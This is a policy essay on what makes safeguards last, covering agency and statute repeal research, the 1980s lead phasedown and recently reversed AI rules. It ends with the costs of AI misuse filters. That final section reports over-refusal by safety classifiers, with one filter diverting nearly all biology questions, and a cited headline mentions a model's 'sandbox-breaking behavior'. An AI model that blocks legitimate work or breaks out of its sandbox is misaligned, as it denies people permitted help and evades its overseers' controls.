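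The risk to an agency was greatest when one party had lost both the White House and Congress to the other. Lewis puts that increase at 236%, apparently by adding up the separate effects. Effects in a Cox model multiply, so the same estimates imply nearly five times the risk. If an agency's yearly risk were 2% under a divided government with a friendly president and House majority, it would rise to almost 10% after such a change.

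Berry, Burden and Howell reached a similar conclusion about spending in *After Enactment* (2010). They tracked federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and found that programmes were more likely to die or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when they were passed. Summarising their result in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of dying or "mutating" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would get through the decade intact.

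*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) gives a reason to doubt that the youngest policies are in the most danger. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians can be expected to wait until they have learned how it performs. The risk of closure would then rise for some years before it fell. This reasoning fits an agency that disappoints its creators better than one its opponents never wanted. The FCC's new chairman, for example, had opposed the network-security ruling from the start.

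Major statutes are much harder to repeal. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) uses newspapers and historical reference works to count 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. In its survival model, repeal was especially likely when the majority party was ideologically united and when it had just returned to power after a long time in the minority.

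Party unity and a long wait for control of Congress each strengthen the other's effect on repeal. Ragusa's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, published by LegBranch, uses the example of the Republicans of 1995, who had waited decades to control both chambers. If they had been one standard deviation more united, a fairly ordinary difference, the probability of repeal would have risen by 208%. For a party that had already controlled both chambers for ten years, greater unity had no effect, presumably because it had already repealed what it wanted to. Tax laws and wartime laws were also more likely to be repealed.

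Ragusa and Birkhead (2020) use the same argument in *Congress in Reverse* to explain why the Affordable Care Act survived. Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against it, but once they could repeal it, they split over what their own voters would lose.

Agency rules have no such protection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, counted 31 new laws early in the 2025–26 Congress, 16 of which cancelled agency rules under the Congressional Review Act (*Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*, 2025). In a few months, Congress therefore cancelled more rules than the number of major statutes it had repealed in a typical decade, though many of those rules were far less important.

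In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant laws Congress later amends. They found that Congress was more likely to amend laws that had passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. One might have expected compromises between the parties to last longest, because both sides have a share in them. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a strong, united coalition is better able than a mixed one to write the law it wants and protect it against later changes.

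This is weaker evidence about reversals than it seems, because an amendment can strengthen a law. The 1990 amendments, for instance, made the Clean Air Act much stricter. A law that stays unchanged for thirty years may also protect people less as technology changes.

### How far the results apply to technical rules

None of these studies covered technical safeguards, and their percentages would be a poor guide to how long a crash test or an emissions limit will last. An agency has staff, a budget and allies on congressional committees, which a rule by itself does not. But a spending programme needs new money from Congress every year or so, while a rule stays in force until someone acts against it. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

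Studies also differ in what they count as an ending. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions changed, even when much of its work continued elsewhere. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Counts of closed agencies therefore overstate how much government activity stopped, while counts of repealed technical rules understate it because they miss rules that the government has merely stopped enforcing.

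Two results probably apply to rules too, at least in direction. A change of party in power should endanger a rule for the same reason it endangers an agency, because it gives people who opposed it at the start the authority to end it. A statute should also protect a rule better than an executive decision does. The four studies contain much less about the companies and members of the public whom a rule affects. Political scientists have studied these groups' part mainly through theory and individual cases.

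### How a policy creates supporters and opponents

Policy feedback occurs when a policy in force creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it lasts. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes it as federal programmes changing the political arena in which later decisions take place.

Paul Pierson set out the mechanism in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy provides resources, which give people a reason to defend it and sometimes the means to organise. It also changes what people know and expect, so they plan their lives around it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) he used this to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had less success than they had hoped in shrinking social spending, since pensioners and other recipients knew exactly what they stood to lose.

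A technical safeguard rarely has recipients of that kind, so its defenders will usually be organisations with money at stake.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with others that wore away, all with the same weakness that the general public gains a little and organised groups lose a lot. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had set fares and assigned routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and new companies entered the market. Within a few years, many airlines could not return to the old system without losing what they had spent, and no agency was left to run it.

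The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but later Congresses restored many of the breaks and raised the top rate. Companies did not have to build anything to comply with the act, and the committees that granted tax breaks kept the power to grant new ones. Lobbyists went back to asking for them. Both reforms had passed with support from both parties, so Patashnik attributes the difference to what happened afterwards.

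Feedback can also destroy a policy. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged better-off pensioners an extra tax to pay for it. Those pensioners were furious, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Patashnik returned to such cases in *Countermobilization* (2023), a book about policies that provoke opposition to themselves. The seat-belt interlock fits this pattern well.

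Designers can try to influence these reactions. *Durable by Design?* (Andrew Jordan and Brendan Moore, 2020) examines European Union climate policies on emissions trading, cars and biofuels, and distinguishes provisions that make a policy hard to change from provisions that let officials adjust it. A policy needs some of both, because a rule that nobody can adjust may gain opponents until they are strong enough to abolish it. The cases also show that designers have limited control. The EU's biofuels target was meant to help the climate, but environmental groups turned against it when they concluded that some crops were displacing forests, and the EU then restricted the fuels it had been promoting.

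Together, these ideas imply that a technical safeguard should last if firms have invested to comply with it and someone would visibly lose from its repeal. Even after investing, though, a company may still gain from repeal if complying also costs it something every year. Investment turns a company into a defender mainly when repeal would let less prepared competitors undercut it. This is one reason car makers, which had invested in cleaner engines to very different degrees, never took a single position on greenhouse-gas limits.

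### The lead limits that survived an attack

Leaded petrol provides a test, because a government that wanted to loosen the limits on lead ended up tightening them. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to raise its octane, which keeps the fuel from igniting too early and damaging the engine. They could get the same octane by refining the fuel further, but the equipment was expensive. Lead harms children's brains, and it ruins catalytic converters, the pollution controls that most new American cars had from the 1975 model year. The EPA therefore made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel and, separately, limited the lead in the rest.

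In 1981 the Reagan administration's task force on regulatory relief, led by Vice President George Bush, chose the lead limits for review. In February 1982 the EPA proposed relaxing them. Small refiners in particular had asked for relief, since they had the least money for new equipment.

By October the EPA had changed course. The old limit for large refiners was an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol, including unleaded. As unleaded sales grew, this let a refiner put more lead in each leaded gallon, from 1 gram when half its sales were unleaded to 2 grams when three-quarters were. The new limit was 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, however much unleaded a refiner sold, and it soon applied to most small refiners too.

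In March 1985 the EPA lowered the limit further, to 0.5 grams effective that July and 0.1 grams effective January 1986, a cut of 91% in less than a year. Congress later banned leaded fuel for road vehicles starting in 1996.

#### What the blood tests added

The evidence of harm had improved just in time. In a national health survey, government researchers took blood from nearly 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that the average blood lead level had fallen 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Refiners' use of lead in petrol had fallen by about half over the same years.

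People were also taking in less lead from food cans and paint, so the parallel fall in petrol lead and blood lead does not prove that one caused the other. But blood lead also rose and fell with the seasons, as petrol sales did, and cans and paint cannot easily explain that pattern. In 1983, a federal appeals court hearing small refiners' challenge to the 1982 rule wrote that the evidence would justify banning lead from petrol altogether.

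The blood tests also gave the rule a political advantage that few safeguards have. Prevented harm is normally invisible, but here a doctor could measure it in a particular child. Anyone who proposed relaxing the limits had to explain why the levels in children's blood should rise again.

#### A cost-benefit result that did not hang on one assumption

In February 1985 the EPA published *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, by Joel Schwartz and colleagues. They estimated that the stricter limit would add $608 million to the cost of refining in 1986, in 1983 dollars. Against this they set the following benefits:

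| Benefit in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Less vehicle maintenance, because lead corrodes spark plugs and exhausts | 914 |
| Less medical care and special schooling for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded fuel | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Lower blood pressure in adults, and so fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths | 5,897 |

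Lower blood pressure makes up three-quarters of the total, but the research behind it was new, so Schwartz and colleagues also reported the result without it. The benefits still exceeded the cost by about $1.3 billion. The savings on maintenance alone were larger than the cost, so the benefits would have exceeded it even if every health benefit had been valued at zero. By contrast, changing a single assumption could reverse the result of the EPA's 2026 analysis of the greenhouse-gas limits. The figure for children was also conservative, because it left out most of what parents would pay to protect a child from brain damage.

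The EPA was assessing its own proposal, so some suspicion is reasonable. But the administration had come to office promising less regulation, and its officials had little to gain from inflating the benefits of a stricter rule. The study did not yet exist in 1982, so it cannot explain why the limits survived that year, but it helps explain how they became so much stricter three years later.

#### Refiners with something to lose

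In 1982 refiners had a friendly government and a proposal that would have given many of them the looser lead limits they had long wanted, yet the industry dropped its opposition to the existing limits. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the politics of lead trading, gives two reasons. The public firmly opposed deregulation, and refiners that had already invested in making high-octane fuel without lead realised that fair competition was worth more to them than looser rules. Without the limits, a rival that had not bought the equipment could use cheap lead and undersell them.

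This is close to what the theory predicts, and refineries did make the investments. Kerr and Newell, in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed a panel of refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that tighter limits led more of them to install equipment that replaced lead. Larger and more sophisticated refineries were the most likely to do so, which explains why the industry was divided.

The EPA still had to give small refiners the relief the administration had promised them, and it did so by letting refiners trade rights to use lead. For example, two refineries that each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter could each use 110 million grams of lead under the 1982 limit. If the first used only 90 million grams, it could sell the right to the other 20 million. The second could then use 130 million grams and put off buying equipment, while total lead use stayed at 220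 million. From 1985 refiners could also bank unused rights and use them before the end of 1987, which made the sudden drop in the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon easier to meet.

*Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading* (Gorman and Solomon, 2002) rates participation as high in lead trading but low or moderate in the EPA's other early trading schemes. *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets* (Kerr and Maré, 1998) found that refineries generally traded efficiently, though they traded less often where finding a partner and agreeing terms was likely to be expensive. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) found that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar policies that allowed neither. It also found that banking helped the country meet its targets sooner, because it gave refiners a reason to cut lead early.

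As *Leading the Charge* points out, supporters had promoted trading as a form of regulatory relief, but it had the unplanned political effect of making stricter regulation acceptable. It gave the weakest firms a way to comply and the strongest firms something to sell that would have become worthless if the government dropped the limits.

The case supports the prediction, but it cannot show which part of the prediction matters most, because every factor favoured keeping the safeguard. The harm was measurable, the benefits were large, and some of the industry stood to lose from repeal. The market for leaded petrol was also shrinking by itself. Every year drivers replaced old cars that could run on it with new ones that could not, so fewer people had a reason to defend lead.

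Air bags, which insurers defended in court, also survived and fit the pattern. Most of the safeguards that governments removed fit it too. Little equipment depended on the census noise, and the people it protected did not know who they were. Nobody lost money when Congress abolished the interlock, and car makers no longer had to install it. The greenhouse-gas limits fit less well, because the government repealed them even though car makers had spent heavily on electric models. But the cost of complying would have kept rising every year, and many companies gained more from repeal than they lost on past investment.

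### Whether party control explains most of it

A sceptic could reply that safeguards fall when the other party wins, and that defenders and design matter little. Much evidence supports this. Ragusa and Birkhead found that party factors had the largest effects on repeal, Lewis found that turnover was one of the main reasons agencies end, and cancellations under the Congressional Review Act come in bursts after a change of government. Similarly, British ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to abolish executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that had met their targets were no safer than those that had missed them.

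But design has an effect of comparable size in the same statistics. In Lewis's estimates, a hostile president multiplies an agency's risk by about 1.67, and a basis in statute multiplies it by about 0.48. Multiplying the two gives 0.8, so a statutory agency under a hostile president was slightly safer than a non-statutory one under a friendly president. Lewis (2004) later found, in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, that agencies Congress had shielded from the president's control lasted longer than those it had not.

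These comparisons may overstate how much an agency's design protects it. An agency with wide support is more likely both to be created by statute and to survive, so some of the apparent protection may come from that support. Statistical controls for size and party do not fully remove the problem, because nobody has a good measure of how popular each agency was when it began.

Party control also predicts when reversals happen better than it predicts which safeguards are reversed. Congress left in place most of the late Biden-era rules it could have cancelled in 2025, and turnover alone doesn't explain why it cancelled some and not others. Turnover also doesn't explain the changes to lead limits, which one president's EPA first proposed to relax and then tightened twice, or to encryption policy, which the Clinton administration reversed without any change of party.

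Legal form offers only limited protection, however. Lewis estimates that when the opposing party controls both the White House and Congress, even a statutory agency faces about two and a half times the risk that a non-statutory one faces under divided government with the original parties still in place. To survive such a change, a safeguard probably needs defenders whom the new majority listens to. In 1982 the lead limits had such defenders among refiners whom the Reagan administration had expected to welcome deregulation.

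## AI rules that have already been withdrawn, narrowed or postponed

Since January 2025, the US government, Colorado and the European Union have each withdrawn, narrowed or postponed some of their AI rules. Colorado and the EU did so before the affected duties had taken effect. Most AI rules are too new for companies to have invested much in complying, so few of them have defenders like the refiners that had already paid to make unleaded petrol.

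### The 2023 executive order and what outlasted it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), dealt with developers of the largest AI models. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make them report regularly on:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these from attackers
- who held each model's weights (the numbers that determine what it produces), and how the company kept them secure
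- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company did in response.

Companies also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier to obtain biological weapons or exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. This requirement applied until the government had written guidance on such tests.

The order provisionally covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required owners to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The order required reporting but set no standard for how safe a model had to be, so it was at most a first step towards a technical safeguard.

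President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, which took only a signature, as with any executive order. A second order three days later told officials to review everything done under the first. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, describes finished documents, such as a government guide to the risks of generative AI, as likely to survive, but not the reporting requirement. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make reporting a regular requirement but never finalized it, and Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped the work. The freeze also stopped a proposal to make cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

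A final reporting rule would have been harder to undo, but by September 2024 Congress could have cancelled any newly finished rule under the Congressional Review Act. To be reasonably safe from this, the Biden administration would have had to finish the rule within about nine months of signing the order.

The AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had set it up under powers it already held, although news reports often credit the order with creating it. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had asked Congress to establish the institute in law. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it (House Science Committee, 2026), and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything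 Biden did* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. It had also just agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Companies take part voluntarily, whereas the 2023 order had made reporting compulsory.

By then the administration had become worried about AI-assisted hacking, mainly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said developers should release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 was much milder. It asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine their most capable models before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*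 (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the 2023 order, and that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the administration was still reluctant to regulate the industry.

Of the six causes, the evidence clearly supports weak legal form, and the change of party seems to explain the rest. Trump's advisers considered Biden's safety policies too burdensome, but the January orders gave no estimate of what the reports cost companies. Critics had a stronger legal argument. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, and some Republicans in Congress thought that collecting data on AI models stretched the act too far. That objection justified asking Congress for a clearer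 law, but not giving up the information. The administration asked to examine models itself 17 months later, which suggests that the information was useful.

### The chip-export rule

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the "diffusion rule", which restricted the export of advanced AI chips to most countries. The rule limited who could buy the chips but did not change the chips themselves, so it was not strictly a technical safeguard. On May 13, two days before most of its requirements were to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

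The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries placed in its second tier. The second complaint was fair, since those countries included allies such as Poland. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had campaigned against the rule. The rule's legal form also made it easier to withdraw, even though it was a full agency rule. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department did not have the usual duties to invite comments and justify a repeal. A change of party and successful lobbying also contributed to the reversal.

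### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. It covered "high-risk" systems, those used to help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or something similarly important. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's likely effects.

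When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators could not agree on a replacement in 2025, so that August they postponed the act's start date from February to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI act, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* recounts. The federal government joined the suit two weeks later, apparently its first attempt to overturn a state AI law since Trump ordered a campaign against such laws in December 2025. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between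 groups, which it said would push them to treat people differently by race or sex. It argued that the act also violated equal protection by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The argument about diversity is more serious, because the act did treat one purpose for discriminating more leniently than others. The other argument would have wide consequences if courts accepted it, since federal employment law has also restricted some unintentional discrimination for more than fifty years. No court ruled on either argument before the legislature replaced the act. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to hold off enforcement, and the judge made their agreement a court order.

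Sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Senate approved it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, was a sponsor of both the replacement and the original 2024 act. CBS News (2026) quoted him as saying of the original, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

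Under the 2024 act, an employer using software to rank job applicants would have had to assess beforehand whether the ranking might disadvantage, say, older people, and manage that risk. The new law drops those duties. From January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes, the employer must instead tell applicants that it uses the software and give anyone it turns down an explanation within 30 days. Applicants can correct mistakes in their data and ask a person to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The developer must supply documents on the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

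These rights help a person whose record contains an error, but they are much less useful against a pattern of bias. A 58-year-old who reads an accurate explanation of one rejection cannot tell from it that the software ranks most people over 50 too low. State anti-discrimination law still forbids such bias, and the new act sets out how to divide the blame between developer and employer, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

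The evidence supports conflict within government as an explanation for Colorado's reversal. The governor had wanted changes since 2024, and in the final weeks federal lawyers were challenging the act in court while the state's own attorney general had agreed not to enforce it. The lawsuit cannot have started the reversal, because the governor's objections and the first postponement came earlier. Weak legal form does not explain it, since the 2024 act was a statute, and neither does a change of party, since Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout.

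Judging by the votes, the act also seems to have lacked committed defenders by the end. Nobody had yet received an explanation or won a job because of it, and companies gained nothing by preserving a duty they had not begun to carry out. Disputed cost is harder to assess as a cause. Industry and the governor called the act burdensome, and an assessment for every high-risk system would have cost money. But because the act never took effect, nobody could measure that cost or how much discrimination the assessments would have caught. The evidence that disputed cost was a cause is therefore little more than lobbying.

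### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates high-risk systems, but its list is longer and its duties are more technical. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications must make it suitably accurate, secure and open to human supervision. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU finished postponing them five weeks before that date. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, the European Parliament endorsed it on June 16 and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on June 29, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

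The new start date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the fields these systems are used in, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to wait because the technical standards were late. The act says a system must be suitably accurate but leaves European standards bodies to work out how to measure this, and a regulator will normally presume that a company following the standards complies. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that businesses were worried about the August date because they lacked standards and technical guidelines. A small software company would have had to guess what regulators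 would accept, and perhaps rebuild its product when the standards appeared. NHTSA faces a similar problem with its unfinished rule on impaired-driver detection.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to comply. Lawmakers could have avoided this by starting the duties on time and postponing the fines until standards existed, though companies would still have had to guess what the law required.

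None of the six causes quite covers a missing standard. Disputed cost comes closest, because companies feared paying for compliance work twice. The act's legal form gave it little protection, even though changing an EU regulation requires the agreement of the Parliament and most national governments. The Parliament elected in June 2024 is also to the right of the one that passed the act, but that probably explains less than the missing standards do, since lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties rather than abolishing them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* stresses that the new timeline is fixed, but if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

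#### Why the duties on general-purpose models stayed

The EU did not postpone its duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers have had to document these models since August 2025, and those who make the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. One explanation is that the duties were already in force. Developers had done the first round of paperwork, so a delay would have saved them less, and lawmakers would have had to remove an existing protection rather than postpone a future one.

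However, the EU did not postpone every part of the act that had yet to start. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, pointed out that the general start date of August 2, 2026 still applied, including to the full enforcement powers of the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Lawmakers could have postponed those powers as easily as the high-risk duties.

Whether compliance guidance was ready explains both outcomes better. Developers of general-purpose models had an official code of practice from July 2025, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. The number of companies probably mattered too. A small group of mostly large developers makes general-purpose models, whereas the high-risk duties apply to employers, banks, schools and their many suppliers. Already being in force may also have helped the general-purpose duties, but because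 they had all three advantages, nobody can tell how much.

### State laws that still stand

The 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations reappears in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers of models trained with more computing power than that. These developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, if either leads to someone being hurt or killed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a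 single incident.

New York has been preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September. That month, Governor Kathy Hochul said the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes (2026), *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

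California's SB 53, a similar law, has been in force since January 2026, and an Illinois law will follow in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes all three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None sets a general level of safety that a model must reach.

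That may be part of why the laws have lasted. They require little of a few rich companies, so it is hard to argue that they cost too much. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even $3 million is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that must register. Opposition has also had little time to build, since only California's law is in force. New York's law may struggle to win public support because its incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Companies may report more candidly as a result, but voters may not find out what the reports helped to prevent.

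Minnesota's stricter law, which bans AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, has survived an early court challenge. It carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. Minnesota's attorney general fought the suit, whereas Colorado's had agreed to wait. The comparison is imperfect because a ban on fake nudes is easier to defend politically than a duty to write impact assessments.

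### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that operate nationally have a fair complaint about state AI laws. Complying with fifty sets of rules could cost far more than complying with one, and start-ups can afford the lawyers less easily than Google can. Congress can solve this by passing a federal statute that overrides state laws (preemption). A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, without any federal safeguards to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban.

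President Trump then acted alone through an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a process for discouraging and challenging state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress, or put pressure on the state. Six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the order, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the administration made a new proposal against state AI laws in July 2026, which specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even though the state had already repealed it.

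Members of Congress have tried to combine preemption with federal duties for AI developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would restrict state AI laws for three years. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to be transparent about them, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

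The pair introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, said its uniform standards were better than a patchwork of state rules. The House sent the bill to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Congress does not appear to have passed any override by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

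Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control both chambers of that Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely. The new majority can stop a bill that only cancels state laws, but it cannot easily impose strict federal duties, because Trump can veto them and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any national law before 2029 will therefore probably be a compromise that gives companies one set of rules and safety advocates federal duties. The state laws give those advocates something to trade, since companies have more reason to accept federal duties if the alternative is complying with several states' laws.

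## Writing AI safety requirements whose costs and errors can be defended

The AI laws that have survived so far mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Lawmakers who required a protection in the AI system itself would have to settle harder questions about how much error and inconvenience users must accept, which models the law covers, and how to tell whether the protection works. Opponents of the census noise, the seat-belt interlock and the car-emission limits all attacked details like these.

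### When most of the blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a law requires AI companies to block requests for help with making biological weapons, and a popular service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. If its filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it would block about 10,000 of them a day to stop at most 100 dangerous ones, so at least 99% of blocked requests would be harmless. Drunk-driver detection has the same problem, but dangerous requests in this example are more than 50 times rarer than drunk trips. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the filter would block ten harmless requests for every dangerous one.

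An opponent can therefore truthfully say that 99 out of 100 blocks are wrong, and a defender can truthfully reply that the filter lets through 999 out of 1,000 harmless requests. Whether the filter is worth having depends on how much harm the wrong blocks do and how much the correct ones prevent. If each wrong block cost the user a dollar's worth of time and the filter caught all 100 dangerous requests, the benefits would cover the costs as long as stopping a dangerous request was worth $100 on average. That is a small sum compared with the harm from a weapon that could kill thousands, though most people who send such requests would probably never build anything.

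The average also obscures which users are most affected. If 1% of all requests concern biology and every false alarm falls among them, the filter blocks one biology question in ten. Nurses, students and laboratory staff would be blocked often, and they would be credible critics of the law.

### What existing filters cost

No government required the filters that AI companies now use, but their effects on refusals and computing give some idea of what a requirement would impose. The fullest figures are in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, and they increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to only about 19 conversations,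 so given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a second version that reduced both compute and wrongful refusals. A check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a more careful check instead of refusing it. If the first check flagged 1% of the 10 million requests in the example, and the second cleared 99% of the harmless requests it received, the service would run the second check on 100,000 requests and wrongly block about 1,000.

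In a month of real use on one model, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. At that rate, the service in the example would still turn away 5,000 harmless requests a day. Anthropic estimated the extra computing at about 1% for another model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computing that a full check on every exchange would need.

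A law that had prescribed the 2025 method would have given opponents an overhead of nearly 24% to quote, and might have prevented companies from switching to the method with less overhead. A safer law would set what share of dangerous requests a filter must catch and what share of harmless ones it may refuse, and let companies find the most efficient way to comply. Someone other than the company should measure both rates, since all the figures above come from the developer of the filters.

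Stronger protections on more capable models have been more intrusive. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model, and the over-blocking became a running joke (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August the company rewrote the filter's rules, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its own tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor (60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company considers the protection as strong as before.

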